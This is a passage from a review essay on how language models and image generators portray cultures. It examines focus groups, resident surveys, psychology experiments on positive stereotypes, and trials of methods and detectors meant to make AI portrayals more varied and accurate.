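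In the same study, a Lebanese woman felt that an image mirrored existing realities, while a British woman found the same "regimented" kind of depiction harmful because it recalled the pictures that the United Nations and aid charities have long circulated. They may both be right, since the Lebanese woman was judging accuracy and the British woman was judging what happens when people see the same accurate thing repeatedly, which is close to Adichie's complaint about the single story.

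Social position explains some disagreements, since a person from a country can be an outsider to most of the peoples in it. In the South Asian discussions, participants from an oppressed caste described the stereotypes about Dalits in depth, and other Indians did not. Artists noticed stylistic errors involving their own traditions.

Some people from the depicted cultures also doubt that they need better pictures. The image generators had failed to produce a print in the style of kalamkari, a traditional Indian textile art, but an Indian participant argued that making traditional art easier to mass-produce also makes it easier to push its makers further into obscurity. A Pakistani participant thought it might be better "to just opt out", because outsiders have already produced so much material that the result could never be representative. A rating scale from 1 to 5 would record that view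 as a low score for quality.

Thick evaluation is slow, can't easily rank two models, and gives the researchers who select the quotations a good deal of power. Both sets of focus groups saw four pictures per prompt, which is far too few to show how often a generator makes a mistake. Asking people for a score and a reason, and publishing the spread of both, would keep most of the benefit on a scale large enough to compare models.

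### What residents put first

*Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, April 2026) compared what language models stress about a culture with what its own people call important. It used survey answers from nine countries: Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. The full survey covered 5,629 people in 13 countries. Respondents wrote in their own words which artefacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important, and one of Google's Gemini models then labelled the answers by category. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all the labels for each country.

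| What residents named | India | Indonesia | Japan | Mexico | France | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 48.4 | 48.1 | 55.6 | 53.0 | 35.7 | 45.2 |
| Social practices and customs | 15.8 | 21.3 | 11.9 | 16.6 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| Food | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 7.2 |
| Values, norms and beliefs | 9.1 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Religious rituals | 9.9 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
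| Dress | 0.8 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku 85 kinds of prompt about each country's culture, five times each. Another Gemini model recorded which of 11 categories each answer mentioned. A category's share was its mentions divided by the mentions of all categories.

The models spread their mentions across many topics, while residents concentrated on a few. Each model's shares differed from the residents' in nearly the same way, with correlations of about 0.97 between models. GPT-4o and Claude matched residents less closely for countries that are culturally further from the United States, but Gemini showed no such trend. Van Liemt and colleagues conclude that the models share a "tourist gaze", which they attribute to similar training data written largely by outsiders.

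The data do not fully support that conclusion, because people typed a phrase or a sentence, such as "Berlin wall", while the models wrote at length. If a model mentions eight categories in every answer, each has a share of 12.5 per cent, even if most of the words are about temples. To match the Indian figure for architecture, a model would have to mention buildings in every answer and, on average, only about one other category. A large gap was therefore almost certain for any model that writes long answers.

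The high correlations between the models' errors have the same cause. Suppose three models spread their mentions evenly over the categories, apart from random, unrelated deviations of about three percentage points. Their errors relative to the residents' average shares would still correlate at about 0.94, because all three would understate the large share that residents give to architecture. The reported 0.97 is only slightly higher, so it isn't much evidence that the models learned a bias from common sources.

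The residents' own answers partly resemble a tourist's. They named buildings more than anything else, and famous buildings are also what tourists photograph. Part of that comes from the labelling, since an Indian answer about gods, goddesses and the symbols in temples counted towards both architecture and religion. Some residents also describe themselves in clichés. One French respondent wrote "La baguette, le béret et les escargots", possibly in earnest. But a Brazilian listed family, education and financial hardship, a list unlikely to appear in celebratory writing.

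The survey answers are more useful on their own than in the comparison. Dress rarely appears in them, making up under 1 per cent of the labels in India, yet it was what the image generators in the focus groups failed to vary. The two aren't strictly comparable, because an image has to show clothes and a survey answer doesn't. But the survey suggests that a generator that represents India mainly through sarees is relying on something few Indians would put first.

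### When insiders write with AI

Many people now write about their own lives with software that suggests the next few words. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested how such suggestions change what people write. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned participants to write alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared whenever the writer paused for a tenth of a second. Participants could accept a suggestion with one key or ignore it by continuing to type.

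With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans in both style and choice of subject, for example by shifting towards Western foods. Agarwal and colleagues report that the Indians' writing lost cultural nuance and that they described their own food and festivals "from a Western gaze". The suggestions also saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians.

The 24 Indians who wrote alone and the 36 who had help were all writing in English on an international website. They may well have explained their festivals as they would to a foreigner, but that can't account for the difference between the two groups. Any two groups using the same assistant might also come to write more alike, so the essays of the 29 Americans who wrote without GPT-4o are the better comparison.

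This result complicates the idea that more text by insiders would solve the problem. If an Indian posts an account of Diwali online that takes its phrasing from GPT-4o, any count by author will treat it as insider text, and a future model may learn from it. The effect could be considerable for a poorly digitised culture, where a few hundred such pages could be a large part of everything its members have published. Nobody in the experiment came from such a culture, so this is a guess.

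Professional writers raised a different worry about Fabula, a story-writing app built at Google DeepMind with the help of 42 writing experts (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, *Fabula*, 2026). The app follows well-known screenwriting manuals. It plans a story as a series of scenes, divided into short steps, with rising tension and a crisis. Some of the writers objected to the idea that one kind of structure could serve every writing culture, and the developers accepted this as a limitation. They mention *kishōtenketsu*, a four-part structure common in Chinese, Japanese and Korean storytelling, as an alternative.

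If these writers are right, a story's plot can be flattened even when its local details are correct, much like the templated children's stories that Bhatt and colleagues described. Fabula guards against cliché by having the model list well-known stories and then avoid them. This may keep it from retelling *Cinderella*, but it would not keep it from giving a highland heroine the wisdom of her ancestors, because that cliché doesn't come from any particular story.

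### Who took part

Many of the survey's respondents answered in their own languages, but the smaller studies relied mostly on people who knew English and were comfortable online. Qadri and colleagues say their participants may largely reflect the urban upper class of South Asia. Agarwal and colleagues recruited through an English-only website. In the Indian focus groups, 17 of the 25 participants used generative AI several times a week.

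Those groups criticised the generator for leaving out Muslim festivals and the dances of India's north-east. But the groups included no Muslims and only one person from the north-east, so mostly other people made these complaints on those communities' behalf. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately did not recruit people of any particular identity, partly because they didn't want to make marginalised people perform their marginalisation for researchers.

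The evidence includes even fewer African and Indigenous people. The 14 interviews included one African, the Egyptian woman, and one person who identified herself as Indigenous, the woman from Bangladesh. The survey behind *Cultural Authenticity* covered Cameroon and Nigeria, but the comparison with the models used nine other countries. Egypt's past is also among the most heavily documented in the world, so an Egyptian's irritation with pharaohs is a poor guide to how a Nuer herder would react to a picture of a cattle camp.

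A developer who wanted an insider's opinion of the highland town would probably recruit through the same channels and find an English-speaking graduate in the capital. That person might have visited the town once on a school trip. They could tell if the national flag was wrong but would have to guess whether the shawls were.

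## Experiments on how positive stereotypes affect people

A flattering picture of someone's culture may irritate them without harming them. Psychologists have tested whether positive stereotypes do harm by randomly assigning some people to hear or read one and comparing them with people who did not. Most of these experiments concern women or ethnic minorities in North America, and in all of them the words or images came from people, not AI models.

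Psychologists who study positive stereotypes mostly think they do harm. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2015), the review *Positive Stereotypes Are Pervasive and Powerful* found some benefits but mainly negative effects on relations between people and between groups. Aaron Kay and Sapna Cheryan, two of the review's three authors, also worked on experiments described below, so the review is not an independent check on those experiments.

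### Liked but not respected

Peter Glick and Susan Fiske's 1996 theory of ambivalent sexism distinguishes hostile sexism, which is openly contemptuous of women, from benevolent sexism, which praises women as warm and caring but treats them as less competent than men and in need of protection. In *BS at Work*, Glick argues that benevolent sexism does harm of its own, and cites a survey of energy industry managers in which women reported receiving less criticism than men. A manager who isn't told what she did badly will find it harder to improve.

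In 2002 Fiske and colleagues proposed the stereotype content model, which sorts stereotypes of social groups by warmth (whether a group means well) and competence (whether it can do what it intends). A group can be seen as high on both, low on both, or high on only one. *The innuendo effect* (Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske, 2012) gives the example of working mothers. People see them as warmer but less competent than childless working women, and are less likely to hire, promote or train them. People also see working fathers as warmer, but not as less competent.

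The model also predicts which groups will get which stereotype. People tend to see high-status groups as competent and groups that compete with their own as cold. A reader who thinks the highland town is poor and threatens nobody would therefore tend to see its people as warm but not very capable. "Hospitable" and "gentle" fit this prediction well. "Resilient" fits less well, and "vibrant" has little to do with either warmth or competence, so the model covers only some of the clichés in AI output.

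### Hearing a compliment about one's own group

In the first of five studies in *When Compliments Fail to Flatter*, Siy and Cheryan (2013) asked 41 US-born Asian American students to work on exercises beside a White student who was secretly working for the researchers. The White student always gave the participant the maths problems and kept the English ones, but told only some of them, "I know all Asians are good at math". Those participants rated their partner more negatively than the others did (3.57 against 2.69 on a seven-point scale) and felt more angry, annoyed and offended (2.81 against 1.74).

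The third study made a fairer comparison because everyone received the same compliment. Siy and Cheryan asked 71 US-born Asian Americans to imagine a classmate praising either "Asians" or "you", for example as hardworking. Praise for the group produced more dislike of the classmate (4.78 against 4.13) and more negative emotion (3.59 against 2.29). Worry about being lumped together with others of their race statistically accounted for the difference. In another study, women reacted similarly to hearing women called nurturing or cooperative.

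These people objected to a loss of variety, even though the tone was kind. But the reaction depends on culture. Siy and Cheryan compared 76 Asian Americans born in the United States with 80 born in Asia. Both groups felt equally lumped together by the stereotype, but only the US-born participants disliked the speaker more for it (5.09 against 3.93). Among those born in Asia, the scores were 4.43 and 4.14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

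In the fifth study, US-born participants first spent two minutes thinking about either how they differed from their family and friends or what they had in common with them. Those who had thought about differences judged the stereotype more harshly (5.13 vs. 3.78). This result is fragile because the study had only 48 participants across four conditions, although a follow-up with 33 people had a result in the same direction.

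Four of the five studies measured reactions to imagined situations, and average dislike was usually near the middle of the scale. Siy and Cheryan cite a survey in which 52 per cent of Asian Americans reacted negatively to being called a "model minority", while 26 per cent reacted positively and 16 per cent had mixed feelings. Highlanders might therefore not be offended to hear that they are proud and resilient. But a complaint that the portrayal treats them as interchangeable doesn't depend on whether they take offence.

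### What a compliment does to other readers

People are less likely to challenge a positive stereotype than a negative one. Siy and Cheryan (2016) note that norms against expressing prejudice have reduced negative stereotypes in recent decades but have had little effect on positive ones. Similarly, tuned models refuse to write insults more often than compliments. In *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, Kay, Day and colleagues (2013) tested whether positive stereotypes are more harmful because people are less suspicious of them.

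Participants in one experiment read an invented newspaper article about a large scientific study. In one version, the study found that Black people scored higher than White people on a test of athletic ability. In another, it found that they scored lower on intelligence. When asked whether the article was biased, 44 per cent of those who read the athletic version noted some bias, compared with 74 per cent of those who read the intelligence version.

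Later experiments added a neutral article about the sea bed. In one, participants then took a survey they thought was unrelated, which asked how far nature explains any differences between Black and White people. In another, they read ten short profiles of men, two of whom had stereotypically Black names, and rated how likely each man was to cheat or be involved in a crime. For that experiment, the negative article described Black people as more violent instead of less intelligent. All scores in the table are on scales from 1 to 9.

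| | Athletic article | Negative article | Neutral article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's own negative emotions | 2.04 | 3.18 | 2.14 |
| Racial differences explained by nature | 6.04 | 4.88 | 5.05 |
| The same, in a repeat of the experiment | 6.97 | 5.77 | 5.67 |
| Black men likely to cheat or commit crime | 5.27 | 4.49 | 4.43 |
| White men likely to cheat or commit crime | 4.74 | 4.53 | 4.38 |

The article calling Black people athletic left readers as calm as the article about the sea bed did, but made them more inclined to attribute racial differences to biology. This essentialising went beyond sport, because the survey questions covered racial differences in general. More surprisingly, the article also made readers more suspicious of Black men than an article calling Black people violent did.

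Kay and colleagues suggest that ideas about a group are linked in memory, so one stereotype brings others to mind. They also suggest that people try to keep prejudice out of their judgements when they notice it, but do not notice it in a positive stereotype. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test this explanation.

The crime result is the weaker of the two main findings. Fewer than 100 people remained in that experiment after exclusions, the key statistical test barely passed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.041), and the paper reports no replication. The team obtained the biology result twice, the second time after measuring participants' beliefs several weeks in advance.

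All these experiments used one stereotype, about bodies, and presented it as a discovery from the journals *Science* and *Nature* that held even in childhood. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that this may have suggested an inborn difference. The results are therefore better evidence against celebratory clichés that also suggest one, such as a chatbot calling a town's people "born traders", than against those that hardly do, such as calling their festival "vibrant".

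### Praise and protest

Compliments can also make people less willing to demand better treatment. Becker and Wright (2011) exposed women to benevolent or hostile sexism in two experiments, with 99 and 92 participants. Benevolent sexism made women less willing to join in collective action, while hostile sexism made them more willing. Women exposed to benevolent sexism were more inclined to think that relations between the sexes were fair and that being a woman had advantages. Two smaller experiments, with 68 and 37 participants, directly strengthened each of these beliefs, and women's intentions to take action fell.

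A shortage of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a portrayal is harmless. Hostile portrayals still aren't preferable, since people who protest against an insult have usually been hurt by it first. What a chatbot tells tourists about the highland town can make its residents less willing to protest only if they see it.

### Leaving out the bad part

The closest human parallel to a tuned model may be a tactful person describing someone else. In *Stereotyping by Omission*, Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues (2012) told 120 students about a fellow student called Pat and asked them to rate from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to make various remarks about Pat to a casual acquaintance.

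When Pat was kind but often made unintelligent comments, the students were very likely to say that Pat was "nice" (5.50) and unlikely to say "nice but stupid" (2.10). When Pat was intelligent but unkind, they preferred "smart" (4.94) to "smart but mean" (3.47). They rarely said anything false. When Pat was both unintelligent and unkind, they were reluctant to say anything and didn't invent a compliment.

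In a second experiment, Pat was Black and the audience varied. When Pat was intelligent but unkind, the score for "smart but mean" was 4.14 when students spoke only to themselves, 3.43 with a close friend and 2.46 with an acquaintance. The score for "smart" barely changed. In a third experiment, participants' worry about how they would come across explained the omissions, while concern for honesty and uncertainty about Pat did not.

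Bergsieker and colleagues then looked for the same habit in stereotypes of whole groups. They used the adjective surveys that Hofmann and colleagues later compared with language models. The original survey covered ten nationalities and ethnic groups. Princeton students first answered it in 1932, and Bergsieker and colleagues repeated it with 135 students there between 2000 and 2007. Favourability scores again run from −2 to 2. "None" in the table means that no commonly chosen word concerned that quality.

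| Group | Overall, 1932 → 2000–2007 | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | −0.76 → 0.25 | −1.27 → none | 0.45 → none |
| Turks | −0.99 → 0.20 | −1.37 → none | −1.73 → none |
| Chinese | −0.12 → 0.79 | 0.58 → 1.15 | −0.58 → 0.06 |
| Germans | 0.89 → 0.49 | 1.01 → 1.03 | −0.32 → none |
| Irish | 0.14 → 0.22 | 1.32 → none | −0.16 → 0.06 |

The overall score for African Americans rose by a full point as the students stopped choosing words about intelligence or ability, though they had not started calling African Americans intelligent. This is close to inversion, because dropping the insults improved the tone without adding anything specific.

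The data fit the theory less neatly than the paper suggests. Under the theory, favourable qualities should survive, yet the stereotype of the Irish lost favourable traits related to competence, and the stereotype of African Americans lost favourable traits related to warmth. In a later study that asked for direct ratings, students rated African Americans as warmer than they were competent, which broadly supports the theory. Some prejudice may also have faded over the 75 years. Bergsieker and colleagues accept that they can't test whether stronger norms caused the change, and Princeton students are an unusual sample.

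Students with nothing good to say about Pat said little, but in Hofmann and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 associated Black people with "brilliant". A tuned model can therefore add praise as well as omit insults, perhaps because its developers want it to answer where a tactful person would change the subject. This could matter for a poorly digitised culture, because a chatbot will usually write a paragraph about the highland town even if it has almost no information about it.

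### What listeners fill in

Bergsieker and colleagues studied speakers and only suggested that listeners might notice the gap. Kervyn and colleagues tested listeners by asking 139 students to imagine choosing a fourth member for a group trip or a class assignment. Other group members had already met the candidate, Pat, and either said that Pat had made a very positive impression or praised only one quality.

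When Pat was described as "very nice, sociable, and outgoing", participants inferred a lower opinion of Pat's competence than after general praise (4.18 against 5.02 on a seven-point scale). When Pat was described as smart and hardworking, inferred warmth fell from 4.98 to 3.84. The inferences also affected decisions. Pat's suitability for the class assignment fell from 5.26 to 3.96 when the description mentioned only niceness.

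In a later experiment, new participants read descriptions written by earlier participants. For an academic task, a woman described in terms of her warmth scored 3.78 for competence, against 5.40 for a woman described neutrally. For a man, the warm description made little difference (4.74 against 4.57). Each average comes from only about 20 readers, but the results suggest that readers fill in missing information with what they already expect of the group, and many people expect a warm woman to be less competent.

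Bergsieker and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Collins, Biernat and Eidelman with a similar result for race. White participants described Black people more favourably than they described White people. But readers who knew the race of the person described formed a worse impression of the Black people, presumably because they discounted the praise.

A tuned model's praise might not have this effect. Kervyn and colleagues asked participants what the speakers thought of Pat, so the result depends on listeners suspecting that a speaker is being tactful. Someone who takes a chatbot for a neutral reference work may simply believe the praise, while someone who has learned that chatbots are polite about everybody may discount it. The descriptions in these experiments were also of individuals, and Bergsieker and colleagues left open whether praising a whole group for one quality makes listeners think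 the group lacks another.

There is some evidence that language models emphasise different qualities for different groups. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, re-examined GPT-3.5's answers about American social groups and measured how favourable the answers about competence were and how often competence came up. Favourability accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in frequency. Blue-collar and white-collar workers, for example, received similarly favourable answers about competence, but competence came up far more often for white-collar workers, a difference that a competence score based only on favourability would not show.

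### The case for favourable portrayals

Almost all these experiments compare a positive stereotype with silence, neutral text or praise for an individual. For someone whose group has mostly been described with contempt, the alternative to a positive stereotype is an insult. One respondent in the survey about the "model minority" label said it was better than being associated with crime and laziness. Kay and colleagues included hostile articles but measured what other readers believed afterwards, not how a Black reader felt. Their readers rejected much of the hostile material as biased. People might be less sceptical of hostility in an ordinary answer from a chatbot they trust, in which case removing it would do more good than the experiment implies.

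Positive stereotypes can also help the people they describe. Siy and Cheryan acknowledge that earlier research had mostly found benefits for members of the group, particularly when reminders of the stereotype were subtle or when members already believed it. In one line of experiments, reminding Asian American women of their ethnicity improved their performance on a maths test. Other research found that performance suffered when people felt pressure from others' high expectations, so the benefit isn't reliable.

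Favourable media can also reduce prejudice. Murrar and Brauer (2018) had some Americans watch a sitcom with varied and relatable Muslim characters, while others watched one with an all-White cast. Those who saw the Muslim characters showed less prejudice against Muslims afterwards, and the difference remained four weeks later. This is a serious objection to any claim that kinder portrayals have no effect. But the sitcom's characters were individuals with jobs, quarrels and jokes, so it improved the variety of people shown and the roles they played as well as the tone. The study therefore supports showing other kinds of people, such as a dentist or a bored teenager, in place of the proud weavers more than it supports adding compliments about the weavers.

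Groups sometimes choose a simplified, favourable image for themselves, a strategy that the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak called strategic essentialism in the 1980s. Members who differ in many ways may present themselves as one people with one identity while that helps them win a political demand, without believing that the identity is natural or complete. Spivak later distanced herself from the phrase because others were using it to excuse essentialism.

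Suppose the highlanders are petitioning for their grazing rights and call themselves "guardians of the mountain". A filter that removed every such phrase from a model's output would interfere with their choice and make its account of the petition less accurate. But the phrase doesn't belong in a story about the town's dentist, where it supports no demand and nobody in the town chose to use it. It may also exclude the families from the coast, who have no flocks. A model trained on the campaign's leaflets may go on repeating the slogan for years, even if the highlanders drop it when the campaign ends.

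### Groups the reader has never met

Most American readers already know negative stereotypes about women and Black people. Kay and colleagues' explanation depends on this, because a compliment can't bring a hostile belief to mind if the reader has never learned one. Praise for an unfamiliar people might therefore be less harmful than praise for African Americans. But the compliment could instead bring to mind what a reader believes about poor countries or "tribal" peoples in general.

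A cliché could also influence readers more when they don't know the people it describes. A Princeton student who reads that Asians are good at maths probably knows an Asian American who isn't, but for a reader in Ohio who knows no highlanders, a chatbot's single paragraph may be most of what they learn about the town. An experiment could test this by giving readers a hostile, a celebratory or a specific account of a people they have never heard of, then asking how alike its members are, how capable they are and whether their traits are inborn. The specific account would need to be just as favourable as the celebratory one to separate the effect of detail from that of tone.

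The Turks in the Princeton surveys are probably the closest these studies come to an unfamiliar people. Modern students skipped the question about Turks more often than any other and agreed less about the answers. Bergsieker and colleagues interpret this as tact by students who had nothing positive to say, but students who knew nothing about Turks would also have skipped the question.

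## Trials of methods meant to add variety and accuracy

When researchers put "hopeful" and "hardworking" before a nationality, GPT-2's stories became more positive but did not reflect better knowledge of the people they described. A more useful remedy would also make the portrayals more varied or accurate, or give the people in them more to do. Researchers have tried changing a model's instructions, its internal workings, the people who judge its answers and the answers those people choose from.

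### When treating groups alike makes answers worse

A common way to test a language model for bias is to swap one group's name for another and check that the answer stays the same. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. A model could do well on such a test by giving every town the same praise, such as calling it vibrant.

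Difference awareness is the ability to treat groups differently where facts or context call for it. Gemini failed to do this when it depicted German soldiers as racially diverse. In another example from the paper, it suggested Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four cover facts, such as which of two countries had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010. The other four cover value judgements, such as whether a Lakota or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest. For half the questions in each set, the right answer is one of the groups, and for the rest, it is that the groups don't differ.

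Suppose a model answers the 1,000 questions where the groups differ and picks the right group 600 times, the wrong group 100 times and "no difference" 300 times. Its difference awareness is 600 out of 1,000, or 60 per cent. If it also singles out a group in 200 of the questions where it shouldn't, its contextual awareness is 600 out of 800, or 75 per cent. Random guessing would score a third on both.

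The researchers tested ten tuned models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored at least 95 per cent on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 75 per cent on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Adding an instruction to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation changed their answer to "neither" when told to be fair. One of the four instructions is a poor test because it said the law forbids considering any protected characteristic, so a model that ignored group differences may only have been following the instruction. That is a weaker justification for wrong answers about employment statistics. Asking for more attention to differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness,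 so no single sentence in a prompt is likely to solve the problem.

These tests measure a narrow kind of accuracy, and at least half of them concern the United States. Whoever writes a question also has to know the right answer. The war bonnet question works because people have written so much about war bonnets. The writer of a similar question about the highland town's shawls would have to know which valley the pattern came from.

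### Models that miss a reference to race

A model can also treat groups badly because it doesn't detect that a prompt might be about a group. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B with its base model, a matched pair that most audits lack. Hofmann, who led the study of African American English, is a co-author.

Some prompts asked the model directly how much it agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". The base model gave biased answers to these prompts 49.6 per cent of the time, and the tuned model 8.1 per cent. Other prompts only asked the model to pair the words. The base model paired "black" with the negative words 64.1 per cent of the time, and the tuned model 91.4 per cent. A rate of 50 per cent would mean no preference.

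Sun and colleagues argue that the tuned model read "black" and "white" as colours, so it did not apply whatever it had learned about avoiding racism. They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B by copying the model's internal activity for those words into a separate question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activity from the base model pushed the answer slightly towards race, while activity from the tuned model pushed it towards colour.

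If that explanation is right, it also weakens the paper's claim that tuning increased racial bias. A model that treats "black" as a colour may pair it with "guilty" because English has phrases like "black mark". The researchers count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is defensible for judging harm, but it is a weaker measure of what the model associates with people. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the tuned model made the biased pairing only 38.5 per cent of the time.

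To reduce the bias, the researchers made the 8B model more aware of race by training it on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about black and white received an answer about racial groups. Biased pairings fell from 97.3 to about 42 per cent, and biased answers to the open questions fell too. However, the trained models more often made positive remarks about race without answering the question. This happened in about 17 per cent of responses when the researchers trained all layers or only the later ones, up from 0.7 per cent before training. When they trained only the early layers, it happened in 3.7 per cent.

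The method reduces hostile associations when a prompt only hints at race, a case where Hofmann and colleagues had found almost no improvement from tuning. It doesn't add variety or knowledge, and it would be hard to apply to the highlanders because the training brought forward a concept of race that Llama already had, and Llama may have no comparable concept of a highlander.

### Preferences from native speakers

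Changing the raters is the most direct response to the worry that outsiders reward familiar praise. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about culture, mainly Chinese, Arab and Japanese, along with about 31,700 answers. Many questions came from existing collections, but these had little about everyday manners, so native speakers studying abroad searched social media for posts about culture shock and wrote questions based on them. This is a clever way to notice customs people normally take for granted, though it probably favours customs that look odd from abroad.

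Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators rated answers from nine models for cultural appropriateness. The researchers then trained four small models to prefer the best answer to each question over the worst. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 10 against human-written answers, and its scores agreed closely with those of native speakers.

| Average mark, before → after | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
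|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

The largest gain was 29 per cent, and the new data usually worked better than general preference datasets several times its size. This is good evidence that native speakers' judgements can improve accuracy as well as tone.

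Guo and colleagues also conclude that models with more initial knowledge benefit more. Mistral's results fit this conclusion, but Llama started well behind Gemma and Qwen in all three cultures and gained more than either. Other evidence in the same paper, discussed below, better supports the idea that knowledge matters.

The study did not measure variety within a culture. Each test question had one reference answer, so a model that always gave the same good answer would get full marks. A second group of annotators largely agreed with the first, but it had only one Arab member. A handful of annotators also can't show how much people within a culture disagree.

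### Giving raters something to choose between

Choosing better raters achieves little if all the answers they see are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed representative samples, 15,000 people in total, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests and chose between answers that reflected different values. For example, someone struggling with a loss could be reassured about their faith or told that healing takes time.

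People's preferences differed widely within every country, but the answers from 21 language models did not. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. If a developer samples four answers from such a model in the usual way, a rater who wants a religious answer will seldom find one, because only 15 per cent of these sets included an answer that expressed traditional values.

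Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", and the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent. They then trained models towards one set of values at a time. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. Those trained on the more varied sets won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

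In these experiments, GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the winners. This setup is fair for comparing the two ways of producing answers, but it doesn't show that people in Brazil or India would prefer the trained models. Training a model to be more traditional also doesn't make its output more varied. The method gives raters better answers to choose from, but a later training step would still have to preserve the variety.

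The team used it to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where people disagreed instead of getting only a single preferred response. Participants explained their choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons. The dataset comes closer than *CARE* to measuring variety within a culture, although all five countries are large and well documented.

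Disagreement within a culture is worth preserving. In Borah and colleagues' study of social dilemmas, participants from five countries agreed least when they judged situations in their own culture. Models could match the majority's choice but not the spread of answers, with a correlation of 0.24 at best. A model could look culturally competent while leaving out people in that culture who disagree with the majority.

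| Method | Tone | Variety | Accuracy | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be unbiased (Wang) | Not measured | Not measured | Usually worse | Not measured |
| Training for awareness of race (Sun) | Fewer hostile associations | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Native speakers' preferences (Guo) | Not measured | Not measured | Better | Not measured |
| More varied candidate answers (Zhang) | Not measured | Wider range of values offered to raters | Not measured | Not measured |

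Each trial covered only one of the four measures, so none can show whether a gain on one came with a loss on another. *Aligned but Flattened* found such a trade-off between matching a culture's preferences and keeping answers diverse. None of the trials measured role, though researchers could count who is the doctor and who is the patient before and after training as easily as they did in finished models.

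### Software that looks for stereotypes

Developers might prefer to detect stereotypes with software rather than change how models are trained. The software would have to identify what counts as a stereotype in a given place. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 728 statements that people from 37 regions had marked as familiar stereotypes or not. One statement, about Mexicans being lazy, is a recognised stereotype in the United States but not in the Netherlands or China.

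The researchers asked Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-5.2 whether each statement was a recognised stereotype in one of those three countries. The models said yes far too often. With English prompts about the United States, GPT-5.2 rejected only 13 per cent of the statements that Americans had not recognised, and Mistral, the best of the four, rejected about 21 per cent.

Writing the prompt in the country's main language sometimes helped, but so did writing it in an unrelated one. For example, Mistral rejected 42 per cent of the unrecognised American stereotypes when the prompt was in Chinese. This makes it less likely that the local language helped only by drawing out local knowledge. Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that safety tuning may make models more cautious with harmful statements, and that its effect is strongest in English. In line with this, Llama's base model did better than its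 tuned version on American stereotypes in English (0.406 against 0.272 on a combined score from 0 to 1), but the tuned models did better in Dutch and Chinese.

Further training on general instructions that contained no stereotypes often improved the results. In the American test, Llama's score rose to 0.401 after training on 200,000 English examples. The researchers can't tell whether such training added cultural competence or just weakened the safety tuning.

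They warn that using current detectors as benchmarks for text generators could "white-wash" biased systems, deliberately or not. A developer could advertise a low stereotype score from a detector that can't reliably recognize stereotypes. A filter built on the same detector would have the same weakness, though the warning covers only benchmarks. It might delete a harmless sentence about highland cattle traders and let through "a proud and resilient people". The study can't show how often this would happen, because every statement in its collection is a stereotype in at least one place, and its main results don't separate compliments from insults.

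A better detector would need better lists of stereotypes. For *SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026), local partner organisations telephoned 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, asked each for 10 to 15 common stereotypes in their preferred language, and paid them. The calls produced 3,534 stereotypes, more than half of them about ethnic groups. The Kiswahili part covers 168 groups or identities that an earlier collection had missed. Phone calls suited the region's oral traditions and spared people from typing on keyboards that lack letters their languages use, but they left out people with no phone or signal.

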